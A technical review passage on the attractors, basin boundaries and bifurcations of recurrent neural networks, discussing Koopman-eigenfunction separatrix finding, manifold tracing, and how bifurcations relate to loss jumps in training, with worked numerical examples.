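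The three linear systems do not depend on k. Their eigenvalues are −2 and −1 at both attractors and 1 and −1 at the saddle, and the eigenvectors always lie along the axes. Judged by their eigenvalues, the systems with k = 2 and k = 100 are equally robust, but the smallest push that switches attractors falls from 0.66 to 0.10. Treating small eigenvalues as a sign of stable memory, as Abulikemu and colleagues do, risks missing such differences.

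The saddle's linear system gives an estimate of the separatrix. If the saddle has one unstable direction, the sign of w · δ determines the side to which a small deviation δ departs, where w is the left eigenvector of the unstable eigenvalue. The linear separatrix is the flat set where w · δ is zero. In the example, this is the y-axis, which is tangent to the true separatrix, a parabola, at the saddle and lies ky² from it at height y. The error is 0.75 where the shortest push crosses the parabola, at a point 0.97 from the saddle and closer to the attractor than to the saddle.

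### A function that is zero on the boundary

Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, locate the whole boundary by training a second neural network. It assigns a number ψ to every state x of the network under study, and its training target is the equation

∇ψ(x) · F(x) = λ ψ(x)

Here F is the velocity of the state and ∇ψ is the gradient, the list of slopes of ψ along each axis. The left-hand side is the rate at which ψ changes as the state moves. The equation therefore makes ψ grow or shrink exponentially along every trajectory:

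ψ(x(t)) = e^(λt) ψ(x(0))

Mathematicians call such a function a Koopman eigenfunction. Dabholkar and Barak choose a positive λ, which makes any nonzero value of ψ grow exponentially as the state evolves. A state on the separatrix stays on it and usually approaches a saddle or an unstable loop. If ψ is continuous there, it stays bounded along the way, so it must be zero on the separatrix. Elsewhere the state ends at an attractor, where ψ can go to infinity.

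For dx/dt = x − x³, the equation with λ = 1 has the exact solution

ψ(x) = x / √|1 − x²|

The function ψ is zero at the unstable point and infinite at the two attractors. Its sign indicates which attractor a state will approach, and its size measures how far along the state is. Between x = 0.01 and x = 0.9, ψ grows from 0.01 to 2.06, a factor of about 206, and ln 206 gives the correct travel time of 5.3. In the two-variable example, replacing x with s gives a function that is zero on the whole parabola.

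Between 0 and 1, the linearizing coordinate for the same system, ½(1 − 1/x²), equals −½ψ⁻². *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relation in another one-variable system with three fixed points. Eigenfunctions built at neighboring fixed points are powers of each other, and the exponent is the ratio of their eigenvalues, here −2/1. Each becomes infinite where the other is zero. The function that is zero at the boundary is better for locating it, because an optimizer can search for a zero.

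Training uses randomly sampled states, and the error is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A function that is zero everywhere has zero error, so Dabholkar and Barak rule it out by dividing the error by a second one, which takes the right-hand side from a different, randomly chosen state. The ratio is small only if the two sides match state by state.

Two kinds of false solution remain. One arises because the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. A function equal to 1 in one basin and 0 in another is constant along every trajectory, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0. Multiplying ψ by this function gives another solution with the same λ, but the new solution is zero throughout a basin and no longer marks the boundary. The remedy is to penalize the ratio of ψ's squared mean to its variance, which favors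 functions that are positive in some basins and negative in others.

The other kind appears when there are several boundaries. Suppose x follows dx/dt = x − x³ and y independently follows dy/dt = y − y³. This system has four attractors, with boundaries along both axes. If A(x) and B(y) solve the two one-variable equations for λ = 1, then A(x)^μ B(y)^(1−μ) solves the joint equation for any μ. With μ = 1, the solution ignores y and misses half of the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak therefore train several functions on clusters of states around different boundary points and combine them with a geometric mean, which is zero wherever any of them is zero. They find the boundary points by repeatedly halving the line between two attractors, running the network from each midpoint to see which half contains the crossing.

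### Tests against simulated crossings

A function that nearly solves the equation isn't guaranteed to put the boundary in nearly the right place, so the method has to be judged by tests. One of the trained recurrent networks had three units and stored two bits, so it had four attractors. Two learned functions captured complementary parts of the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak found that, from one starting state, a push along the computed direction took the network to the new memory, while a push of the same size aimed straight at that memory did not. This single comparison shows that a trained network can behave like the parabola example, but not how often that happens.

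The boundary of a 64-unit network can't be inspected by eye, so Dabholkar and Barak tested ψ along curves through the state space. They trained a network of that size to store one bit and drew random smooth curves from one memory to the other, each of which must cross the separatrix. They ran the network from 100 points along each curve to find the true crossing, then compared it with the point where ψ changed sign. The two agreed closely in their plots, but they give no average error.

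They then searched for the state with ψ = 0 closest to a given starting point. It was nearer than the crossings on the direct line to the other memory and on the random curves. Random curves in 64 dimensions are unlikely to pass near the shortest crossing, so finding a nearer one is a modest achievement. The improvement over the direct line matters more, because someone without a map of the boundary would naturally aim at the target.

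A follow-up post, UniReps' *Separatrix Locator*, removes the infinities at the attractors, which are hard for a neural network to fit. It replaces ψ with ψ/√(1 + ψ²), which has the same zeros but levels off at 1 and −1. For dx/dt = x − x³, the new function is simply x. The post applies this version to a published 668-unit network that reproduces recordings from the motor cortex of mice. The predicted crossings again agreed closely with simulated ones, and the computed pushes were smaller than pushes toward the target attractor. Such calculations could help neuroscientists choose which cells to stimulate with light to change an animal's decision. But a real experiment can drive only some cells, so the smallest push it can use may differ from the smallest in the full state space.

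Fixed-point analysis has nothing to find when the boundary is a loop. Dabholkar and Barak built a system that rotates at a constant rate while its distance r from the center follows

dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³

The stable loops have radii 1 and 3, and the separatrix is an unstable loop of radius 2. The system has no fixed points, so there is no saddle to linearize, but the learned function ψ was still zero at r = 2, as it should be. Another test used a fitted model of 11 groups of gut bacteria in mice, which has a healthy and a diseased stable state. In the plane through these two states and the origin, the zeros of ψ lay close to the boundary that earlier researchers had found by simulating a grid of starting states.

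All these boundaries hold for constant input, and the perturbations are instantaneous displacements of the state. A sustained input pulse also changes the dynamics while it is on, so to apply the map, an analyst has to simulate the network to the end of the pulse and check which side of the boundary the state is on.

### Tracing the boundary outward from a saddle

In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), an analyst can extend the saddle's flat patch piece by piece. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network is exactly linear apart from a constant. Flat walls therefore divide the state space into regions, each with one linear rule, and linearization is exact up to the nearest wall.

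*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) uses this structure to compute stable and unstable manifolds. The stable manifold of a saddle is the set of states whose trajectories converge to the saddle, and the unstable manifold is the set of states reached by trajectories that leave it. If the saddle has one unstable direction, its stable manifold has one dimension fewer than the state space, so it can separate basins of attraction.

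The computation starts in the region containing a saddle, where the decaying eigenvectors span the stable manifold exactly. Eisenmann and colleagues sample points on this flat piece and run the network backward until the points enter neighboring regions. There they fit a new piece through the points, flat or curved depending on the local eigenvalues, and repeat the procedure from that piece. They compute the unstable manifold the same way, but start from the growing eigenvectors and run the network forward.

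Running a network backward requires each state to have only one predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this during training with a penalty on regions where the Jacobian has a negative determinant. To run the network backward, they guess which region the previous state was in, then check the guess by running the network forward. If the check fails, they try neighboring regions.

After tracing the boundary between basins of attraction, an analyst can measure an attractor's robustness as its distance from that boundary. A 15-unit network trained on a two-choice decision had two stable points, about 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither choice was much easier to overturn than the other. A 25-unit network that reproduced the membrane voltage of a cortical neuron had a stable resting point and a 38-step cycle that corresponds to rhythmic spiking. The resting point was about 1.2 from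 the boundary, and the lowest point of the cycle was about 2.3 away, so starting the spiking from rest can take a smaller push than stopping it from that point in the cycle.

The distances are only as accurate as the traced surface. To check a surface, Eisenmann and colleagues ran the network from states on it and from random states nearby, and measured how close each run came to the saddle. The surface scored 0.95 for the decision network and 0.76 for the neuron network, where 1 is the best possible score. Numerical error may explain part of the shortfall, because some states approach the saddle slowly and small errors push them off the surface before they arrive.

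In two of the two-variable test systems, the boundary around the stable point was the stable manifold of a saddle cycle rather than a saddle fixed point. The cycle repeated every three steps in one system and every four in the other. A search for fixed points alone would have missed both cycles.

Manifold tracing can also reveal chaos, in which tiny differences between states grow exponentially while the states remain bounded. If the stable and unstable manifolds of a saddle cross at an angle at some other point, the trajectory through that point leaves the saddle and later returns to it. Every state on that trajectory is also a crossing, so the two surfaces fold through each other infinitely many times. The Smale–Birkhoff theorem implies that the motion is then chaotic. Eisenmann and colleagues found such crossings in a two-variable system and confirmed them with a separate analytical calculation.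 If the saddle lies on a basin boundary, the folding gives the boundary detail at every scale, and two almost identical perturbations can lead to different attractors. Their method cannot draw such a boundary, because it builds the surface from simple pieces.

Their evidence for chaos in an 80-unit network fitted to a human heart recording is weaker. In that network, the unstable manifold of one saddle crossed the stable manifold of a different saddle. They treat this as proof of chaos, but such a crossing guarantees chaos only if further crossings lead back to the first saddle. The network's Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average growth rate of tiny differences, was slightly positive (0.0074). This also suggests chaos, though they did not consider it conclusive.

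### Extending a local solution over a whole basin

Netto, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Locally, Extend Globally*, start at the attractor instead of the boundary. They learn an eigenfunction φ whose eigenvalue λ is one of the attractor's own, using data from small disturbances. The learned function is accurate only near the attractor. To evaluate it at a distant state x, they run the full model until the state enters a small region where φ is reliable. If this takes a time τ and the state arrives at z, then

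φ(x) = e^(−λτ) φ(z)

States outside the basin never arrive, so the extended function exists exactly on the basin.

The test case was a model of one electrical generator connected to a large grid, with two variables, the generator's angle and speed. A standard estimate based on the linearization, checked against the full model, certified 8.3% of the basin as safe. The best learned function certified 66.1%. When the training data came from across the basin, no function certified more than 0.1%, because large swings that the chosen formulas could not represent dominated the fit. With the extension, a starting region of 54 grid points recovered the whole basin at the resolution of the grid. Trajectories from all 58,654 grid points in the basin reached that region within 8.09 seconds, and none from the other grid points did.

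Here the simulation determines which grid points belong to the basin, based on whether their trajectories arrive. Netto and colleagues note that a small ball justified by the linearization could also serve as the starting region. The eigenfunction also shows which states return in step with each other and how long the return takes.

### What the methods cost in larger networks

To learn where a particular push leads, an analyst only needs to run the network once from the displaced state. The other methods are worth the extra effort for finding the smallest push that leads to a different attractor, or for describing the whole boundary between basins.

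| Method | Main work | Growth with network size | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a given push | One run | Cost of a run, roughly the square of the number of units if all are connected | No practical limit |
| Learned ψ (Dabholkar and Barak) | Training a second network | No known rule; about 5 minutes for 64 units | 668 units, in the follow-up post |
| Manifold tracing (Eisenmann and colleagues) | Fitting one or more pieces per linear region | Up to 2^P regions for P ReLUs, far fewer if the trace keeps to regions that the data visit | 100 units |
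| Extension along trajectories (Netto and colleagues) | One run per state | Exponential in the number of variables for a full grid | 2 variables |

The difficulty of learning ψ depends on more than the number of units. Training took up to 20 minutes for the 11-variable bacterial model, longer than for the 64-unit network, which has a single boundary between two memories. A network with many memories has many boundaries, and the published tests on trained networks cover at most four memories.

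The run time of manifold tracing depends more on the number of ReLUs than on the number of units. At a fixed number of linear regions, adding units hardly changed the run time. Eisenmann and colleagues' larger networks had only a few ReLUs, and their other units were linear. A standard ReLU network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible regions, so tracing is practical only if the boundary passes through a small share of them.

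The grid in the generator study had 122,301 points, about 350 per variable. At that resolution, ten variables would require about 10²⁵ points. Evaluating the extended function at a single state still takes only one run, so the method can be used for chosen states in larger systems. Runs that start near the boundary take longer because the state stays near a saddle for a while. Netto and colleagues give the delay as about ln(1/d)/λ_u, where d is the distance from the boundary and λ_u is the saddle's growing eigenvalue.

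### The case for starting from local analysis

Defenders of fixed-point analysis can point to more than that delay formula, which uses a local eigenvalue to predict something about trajectories that start far away. If states on the two sides of a saddle go to different attractors, the saddle lies on the boundary between their basins. Sussillo and Barak's pulse test in the 3-bit memory network confirmed this for one pair of memories. The eigenvectors at the saddle also give the boundary's tangent there, and the network's equations determine how the boundary continues from that point.

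This can work well, as the parabola example shows. With k = 2, suppose we run the equations backward from (0, 0.01), on the saddle's flat patch. This starting point misses the true separatrix by 0.0002. But deviations from the separatrix that grow in forward time shrink in backward time, so at a height of 0.61, where the shortest push crosses the separatrix, the error is only about 0.000003. Netto and colleagues computed the exact boundary of their generator's basin by running backward from its two saddles. Manifold tracing in ReLU networks also starts from saddles, and Dabholkar and Barak use the attractors as endpoints when they search for boundary points.

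With two variables, a single backward run traces one arm of the boundary. In a 1,000-unit network the boundary has 999 dimensions, too many to cover with separate runs, so the newer methods fit surfaces or functions instead. Eisenmann and colleagues also note that tracing recovers all the relevant boundaries only if the initial search has found all the saddles. An analyst can partly check for missed saddles by starting simulations along paths between two attractors, finding where the destination changes, and seeing whether runs from that point linger near a saddle the search found.

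## Small changes of input or weights that change the regime

A small change to a network's input or weights often leaves its attractors and basin boundaries almost unchanged, and analysts usually assume that it will. But at certain values of the input or weights, even a tiny change creates or removes an attractor.

### Structural stability and bifurcation

A dynamical system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its rule preserves its qualitative behavior. This means that a continuous, reversible change of coordinates maps the original system's trajectories onto those of the altered system and preserves the direction of time. A bifurcation occurs at a value of an input or weight where the system is not structurally stable.

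Most fixed points survive small changes. Suppose the velocity F depends on the state x and on a parameter p, which may be an input or a weight, and x* is a fixed point. Changing p by Δp moves the fixed point by approximately

Δx = −F′(x*)⁻¹ (∂F/∂p) Δp

The Jacobian F′(x*) is invertible only if no eigenvalue is zero. If no eigenvalue has zero real part, the number of stable and unstable directions also stays the same as p changes. As with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, this holds over some range of p, but the theory doesn't give the width of the range.

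### A unit that loses one of its stable states

Take the single self-exciting unit again, now with a constant input b:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + b

The slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 2 tanh²(x), which is also the eigenvalue at a fixed point. At b = 0, the upper stable state is x = 1.915, where the slope is −0.834. The formula for Δx predicts that this state moves by Δb/0.834, about 1.2 times the change in input.

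| Input b | Upper state, predicted from b = 0 | True upper state | Eigenvalue at the true state | Unstable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 | −0.83 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1.68 | 1.66 | −0.73 | 0.21 |
| −0.4 | 1.44 | 1.35 | −0.52 | 0.46 |
| −0.5 | 1.32 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 0.67 |
| −0.53 | 1.28 | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.82 |
| −0.6 | 1.20 | none | none | none |

At b = −0.5, the linear prediction is off by about 0.2. At b = −0.6, it still gives a plausible value of 1.20, but the upper state no longer exists and the unit settles at −2.58.

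The upper state disappears when it meets the unstable point. One of them has a negative slope and the other a positive one, so where they merge the slope has to be zero. Setting 1 − 2 tanh²(x) to zero gives tanh(x) = 1/√2, or x = 0.881. The velocity must be zero there too, which requires

b = x − 2 tanh(x) = 0.881 − 1.414 = −0.533

This is a saddle-node bifurcation, although with only one variable the "saddle" is just an unstable point. Raising the input back to −0.5 doesn't undo the change, because the unit is now in the lower state, which exists until b reaches +0.533. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis.

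Close to the bifurcation, let ε be the remaining distance b + 0.533 and d the deviation from x = 0.881. Then

dd/dt ≈ ε − 0.707 d²

The two fixed points lie at d = ±1.19√ε, with eigenvalues of about ∓1.68√ε. The eigenvalue of the stable state approaches zero as the bifurcation nears, so the state recovers more and more slowly from small pushes. An analyst who measures the eigenvalue at several inputs can use this as a warning. But because the eigenvalue shrinks as √ε, a straight line through its values at b = −0.4 and b = −0.5 puts the bifurcation at −0.62, well past the true value. A line through the squared eigenvalues gives −0.54.

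Measurements at b = 0 alone predict the threshold much less accurately. The linear model has no threshold, and adding the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion gives a threshold of −1.09, twice as far from b = 0 as the true one.

The warning also appears only at the fixed point that is about to disappear. As the input b falls from 0 to −0.533, the eigenvalue at the lower state goes from −0.83 to −0.95, so that state becomes more stable. If b instead rises from −0.6, a new stable state with value 0.881 appears. Until then, the lower state is the only fixed point, and its eigenvalue stays far from zero.

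A change of weight can cause the same bifurcation. If the unit excites itself with weight w instead of 2, it has two stable states only when w exceeds 1 and the size of b is below

√(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)

For w = 2 this is 0.533. At b = −0.5, lowering the weight from 2 to 1.95 removes the upper state, although linearization predicts that the state only moves from 1.10 to 0.96.

### Pitchfork, Hopf and global bifurcations

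With b = 0, the same unit undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation as w increases past 1. The fixed point at zero has eigenvalue w − 1, so it is stable while w is below 1, where it is also the only fixed point. When w passes 1, it becomes unstable and a new stable fixed point appears on each side of it. At w = 1.1, these are at about ±0.55.

The pitchfork depends on exact symmetry between positive and negative activity. With an input of 0.01, the unit's resting state moves upward continuously as w grows, and the other two fixed points appear away from it, in a saddle-node bifurcation at w = 1.06. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) lists only two typical local bifurcations for a network with one varying parameter, the saddle-node and the Hopf, and treats the pitchfork as typical only under a symmetry. Training seldom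 produces exact symmetry, so an apparent pitchfork in a trained network is more likely to be a smooth drift with a saddle-node nearby.

In a Hopf bifurcation, the real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues μ ± iω changes from negative to positive. The fixed point remains but changes stability, and a limit cycle appears or disappears. In the earlier equation for oscillations, dr/dt = μr − cr³, the kind of change depends on the sign of c. If c is positive, a stable loop grows out of the fixed point once μ exceeds zero, so the oscillation starts small. If c is negative, an unstable loop surrounds the stable point while μ is below zero and shrinks onto it as μ rises. When μ passes zero, the state moves to whatever attractor lies farther out. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so we can use them to predict the change but not whether it will be gradual or abrupt.

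In discrete time, the critical magnitude for an eigenvalue is one. An eigenvalue reaching +1 gives a saddle-node bifurcation, and a complex pair reaching magnitude one gives a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation. An eigenvalue reaching −1 gives a period doubling, after which the network alternates between two states.

Global bifurcations involve whole trajectories, and no eigenvalue at a fixed point announces them. Suppose a state rotates around the origin at a constant rate ω while its distance follows

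dr/dt = −r + cr³ − r⁵

The origin is stable, with eigenvalues −1 ± iω for every value of c. At c = 2.5 there is also a stable loop of radius 1.41 and an unstable one of radius 0.71. As c falls, the loops approach each other, and at c = 2 they meet at radius 1 and disappear. A network that was oscillating on the outer loop then spirals into the origin. The eigenvalues at the origin don't reveal that this change is coming, but linearizing around the outer loop would, since the rate of return to it falls to zero as c approaches 2.

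A homoclinic bifurcation is another global change. Typically, a limit cycle grows and its period lengthens until the cycle touches a saddle and vanishes. The saddle exists both before and after the bifurcation, and none of its eigenvalues is near zero.

### Telling a bifurcation from a steep response

A small change in input can cause a large change in behavior without a bifurcation. With a weight of 0.99, the unit has exactly one fixed point at every input b. Changing b from −0.01 to 0.01 moves that fixed point from −0.28 to 0.28. The fixed point moves continuously, but it would look like a jump in an experiment that changed b in steps of 0.02.

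Establishing a bifurcation requires following individual fixed points or cycles in small steps until one disappears or changes stability. For a saddle-node, reversing the sweep also helps. The unit with weight 2 stays in its new state when the input returns to its earlier value, while the unit with weight 0.99 retraces its path. Published studies differ in how many of these checks they include, and some report only the jump.

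### Changing the input

Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, calculated exactly where the boundaries between regimes lie for networks that follow x(t+1) = tanh(W x(t) + u), where W holds the weights and u the inputs. They treat the slopes of the units as the unknowns:

1. At a fixed point, unit i has the slope ψᵢ = 1 − xᵢ². The Jacobian is W with each row multiplied by the slope of its unit.
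2. The eigenvalue condition for a given bifurcation becomes an equation in the slopes alone. For a saddle-node it is det(J − I) = 0, where J is the Jacobian and I the identity matrix.
3. Each solution for the slopes gives the activities, xᵢ = ±√(1 − ψᵢ).
4. The input that produces this fixed point is u = artanh(x) − W x.

With a single unit of weight 2, the condition is 2ψ = 1. The activities are then ±0.707, and the critical inputs are −0.533 and +0.533, as in the continuous unit.

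Step 3 gives two possible activities for each unit, so for n units, a single boundary expressed in slopes can split into up to 2ⁿ branches when expressed in inputs. Three units give up to eight branches, and 100 units give up to about 10³⁰. Haschke and Steil consider it infeasible to compute or draw all the branches for more than three units. Restricting a large network to a few input channels doesn't help much, because the number of branches depends on the number of units.

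Their example network has two units that produce a rhythm and a third that receives it. The weights between the first two are

[[0.7, −1.1], [1.1, 0.7]]

With no input, the eigenvalues at the origin are 0.7 ± 1.1i, with magnitude 1.30, so the units oscillate. Input pushes the units toward the flat ends of the tanh curve, which lowers their slopes. When both slopes fall to 0.767, as they do at the input (0.72, −0.34), the magnitude is one. This input lies on the boundary of a roughly circular region. The network oscillates for inputs inside the region and comes to rest for inputs outside it.

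The third unit excites itself strongly enough to have two stable states over a range of its own input. When Haschke and Steil raised and then lowered that input, the unit switched with hysteresis between two periodic orbits. Within a regime, the size of its oscillation varied smoothly with the input. The network therefore has both proven bifurcations and smooth changes, and an observer who saw only a few input levels might mistake one for the other. Haschke and Steil chose the weights by hand, and their formulas cover only bifurcations of fixed points.

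For a trained network, an analyst can instead search for fixed points at mixtures of two inputs that the network uses. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo did this in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, changing the mixture from one input to the other in steps of 0.05. The networks had never received the intermediate inputs in training.

One 256-unit network had to remember a direction and later report it. During the memory period, its fixed points formed an approximate ring, and each position on the ring stored a direction. The ring was present at every mixture of the memory and response inputs, but it gradually turned as the input shifted from one to the other. As a result, activity that had no effect on the output during the memory period began to drive it during the response period. The turning of the ring produced this large change in behavior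 without any detected bifurcation.

In a 128-unit network trained on 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues tracked the fixed point nearest to the final state as the input changed gradually from one task's to another's. Between two tasks that sorted stimuli into categories, this fixed point was unstable and moved smoothly, with no change in stability. Between a task with a delayed response away from the stimulus and one with an immediate response toward it, the nearest fixed point jumped a long way and the largest eigenvalue crossed one, which they interpret as a bifurcation.

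The jump is good evidence that the two tasks rely on different fixed points, but weaker evidence that a particular fixed point was lost. At each mixture, the analysis selected the fixed point closest to where the activity ended, and the network had up to hundreds of others. If the activity ends in a different basin, the analysis selects a different fixed point even though every fixed point still exists. The eigenvalue can then cross 1 because it belongs to another point. Following each fixed point separately through smaller steps in the mixture would show whether any was lost.

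Driscoll and colleagues also warn that a different path between the same inputs might show no bifurcation. If the single unit's weight stays at 2, its state jumps as the input moves from 1 to −1. But if the weight is lowered to 0.5 before the input moves and raised back to 2 afterward, the unit has one stable state throughout, and that state moves continuously from 2.99 to −2.99. So two fixed points may be connected by a smooth path even if the state jumps on another path.

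Whether a task needs new fixed points also seems to affect learning. In another experiment, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, then taught them a third by adjusting only the input that identifies it. The third task required remembering a stimulus and responding in the opposite direction. Five networks that already knew an "opposite" task learned quickly, and in the example analyzed, the relevant fixed point moved smoothly between the old and new task inputs. Five networks without that experience learned slowly and variably, and in the example analyzed, the dynamics changed qualitatively between the two inputs.

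A network can also change its behavior abruptly when its input and weights are the same before and after the change. Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks, introduced earlier, switched among four rhythms after pulses lasting 100 steps. The input between pulses was zero whichever rhythm was running, so the same dynamics supported all four rhythms. The pulses were large perturbations that moved the state across a basin boundary, or at least from one long-lived state to another. Yamaguti and Nakamura searched for fixed points only with the input off, so their analysis doesn't show whether a bifurcation occurs during the pulse.

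They found three mechanisms in their 20 networks. Slow and fast rhythms recruited different groups of neurons, the average activity of the whole network shifted, and the neurons changed their timing relative to one another. In one network they examined in detail, the shift in average activity moved the state from near one unstable fixed point to near another. The first point had an unstable oscillation at 27.7 Hz and the second at 34.4 Hz. The freely running network oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz, so the local frequencies were fairly accurate.

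The change in average activity also changed the units' slopes, and therefore the Jacobian. When Yamaguti and Nakamura gradually changed the slopes from one set to the other, the unstable frequency, which explains the output's frequency, moved continuously from the slower band to the faster one, even though the output itself had switched abruptly. This calculation uses Jacobians at average activities, and it doesn't show that the network could sustain a rhythm at the frequencies in between.

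The change in timing shows why it is risky to infer a bifurcation from the output alone. When the networks switched from the 8–13 Hz rhythm to the 14–29 Hz rhythm, the slower rhythm vanished from the output, which is the average over all neurons. In 13 of the 20 networks, it continued in individual neurons. In one of these, 98 of 100 neurons kept more than half of their slow oscillation, and its amplitude nearly doubled on average. The neurons were out of step, so their contributions canceled in the output. In the other seven networks, the slow oscillation faded in the neurons themselves. The same change in output therefore had two different causes, which no analysis of the output could distinguish.

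Yamaguti and Nakamura also held some neurons at their average activity. Freezing the fastest 10% nearly eliminated the two fastest rhythms, while freezing the slowest 10% left those rhythms with a median of 79% and 96% of their power. The fast rhythms therefore depend on the fastest neurons, and a modest change to the network can abruptly remove them. This loss may well involve a Hopf bifurcation, but the smallest step froze ten neurons at once, and nobody tracked the fixed points or cycles between steps.

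### Changing the weights during training

Training changes the weights in many small steps, guided by the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to each weight. Gradients "explode" when they become extremely large and "vanish" when they shrink toward zero, and either can stall learning.

In the early 1990s Kenji Doya pointed out that training can push even a single unit through a saddle-node bifurcation, and suggested that this makes gradients explode. The one-unit example shows why, because its resting state moves by 1/|λ| per unit change in b, where λ is the eigenvalue. This sensitivity is 1.2 at b = 0, 3.5 at b = −0.5 and about 21 at b = −0.532, and it grows without limit as b approaches the critical value. Rosenbaum, who studied how to train fixed points in recurrent networks, attributes part of ordinary gradient descent's poor performance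 to singularities in the loss.

The bifurcation can also make a target impossible to reach. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) describes a unit that follows x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + b) and has to settle at −0.25. Training lowers w to bring the stable state closer to the target, until that state disappears at the bifurcation and the output jumps to the upper branch. A stable state at −0.25 needs w(1 − 0.25²) < 1, so w has to be below 1.067. It also needs b = 0.25w − 0.255. If the bias is fixed above about 0.011, no weight meets both conditions, so training the weight alone cannot make −0.25 a stable output.

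Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, reproduce Doya's diagram for a unit with weight 5 and an adjustable bias, and refine the conclusion. They argue that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for gradients to explode, but that it is sufficient for the state to cross a boundary between basins of attraction.

The unit with weight 2 illustrates both halves of the argument. Suppose every run starts at x = 0.69. At b = −0.50 the unstable point is at 0.67, so the unit ends at 1.10. At b = −0.51 the unstable point is at 0.705, above the starting state, so the unit ends at −2.48. The outcome jumps although no bifurcation lies between the two inputs. If the unit instead rests in its lower state, changing b from −0.5 to −0.6 crosses the bifurcation but moves the unit only from −2.47 to −2.58. Similarly, Huang and colleagues'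 larger memory networks lost their eight stable points without failing at the task.

A jump in the loss during training is also ambiguous because a tanh network that runs for a fixed number of steps has a loss that varies smoothly with its weights, even across a bifurcation. The loss is discontinuous only for infinitely long runs. Pascanu and colleagues show this for one unit that has to reach a target after 50 steps. Its loss surface has a steep wall, and when training reaches the wall, a single step can move the weights far away. Their remedy, gradient clipping, shrinks any gradient above a set size, which keeps the weights near the wall but does not remove it.

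Tsung and Cottrell (1993), in *Hopf bifurcation and Hopf hopping in recurrent nets*, trained two units to oscillate. Learning brought the weights to a point where a small change in any one weight created a stable limit cycle through a Hopf bifurcation. Further training produced the cycle and soon destroyed it again. Fixed points and eigenvalues computed at one moment of such training could be wrong a few updates later.

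The strongest link between bifurcations and gradients comes from Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*. They study piecewise-linear networks, which follow

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W max(z(t−1), 0) + h

apart from any external input. The matrix A is diagonal, W holds the weights between units, and h is a constant bias. Because the rule is linear between flat walls, its bifurcations differ somewhat from those of smooth networks. Eisenmann and colleagues prove results about three of them.

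In a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches +1. The gradient then provably tends to infinity for every starting state in the basin of that fixed point or cycle. With one variable and no ReLU term, the rule is z(t) = a z(t−1) + h, and the fixed point is h/(1 − a). For h = 1, raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the fixed point from 10 to 100 and increases its derivative with respect to a from 100 to 10,000.

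In a border-collision bifurcation, a fixed point or cycle reaches a wall between two linear regions and either changes its character or disappears together with another one. Their theorem gives a gradient that tends to zero in this case. In the one-variable rule, the slope of the fixed point z* with respect to the weight a is z*/(1 − a), which vanishes when z* reaches the wall at zero. The slope with respect to the bias h is 1/(1 − a), which doesn't vanish, so the result holds for the weight but not for the bias, at least in this simple case.

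The third is a degenerate flip bifurcation, in which an eigenvalue reaches −1 and infinitely many two-step cycles exist nearby. It coincides with the border collision of a two-step cycle, so Eisenmann and colleagues also derive a vanishing gradient there. They state all three results for networks of any size, with or without input.

They then looked for these events in training. In the first experiment, they trained only two parameters of a small network to learn a 16-step cycle, so they could plot the whole loss surface. The bifurcation curves lined up closely with cliffs in the surface. On both training paths they show, the loss jumped and the gradient surged just as the path crossed a bifurcation curve.

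In the second, a network with six state variables, 20 hidden ReLUs and 272 parameters learned the membrane voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron. The loss curve had several steep jumps. Eisenmann and colleagues examined one of them, using a search algorithm called SCYFI to find as many fixed points and cycles as they could at each update. The jump coincided with a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. The network reproduced the neuron's spikes quite well shortly before the bifurcation, but its activity diverged toward minus infinity when the bifurcation occurred.

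Eisenmann and colleagues identified the type of bifurcation at that jump and have a theorem that predicts the exploding gradient, so their evidence is stronger than a coincidence in time. It doesn't show what share of loss jumps in ordinary training have this cause. They also cite conflicting earlier work. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and found none, while Rehmer and Kroll observed large gradients at bifurcation boundaries.

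### Training that avoids some bifurcations

Eisenmann and colleagues also explain why a technique called generalized teacher forcing makes training smoother. At each step, training replaces the network's state with a mixture of that state and one inferred from the data:

(1 − α) × network state + α × state inferred from data

The mixing multiplies every Jacobian by 1 − α. The sum of the norms of A and W, r, limits how much the unforced network can stretch a deviation in one step. If (1 − α)r is below one, every deviation shrinks, so no eigenvalue can reach +1 and no degenerate transcritical bifurcation can occur. For r greater than one, this condition holds when α > 1 − 1/r, so a network with r = 2 needs α above 0.5 to meet it.

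In their example, a ten-variable network learned a two-dimensional cycle. Without forcing, its loss curve had several sharp jumps, which they associate with bifurcations. With α = 0.1, the curve was smooth and the final loss was much lower. The theorem guarantees this only if r is below about 1.11, so the smoothness may come more from the forcing keeping the network near the right behavior than from the guarantee.

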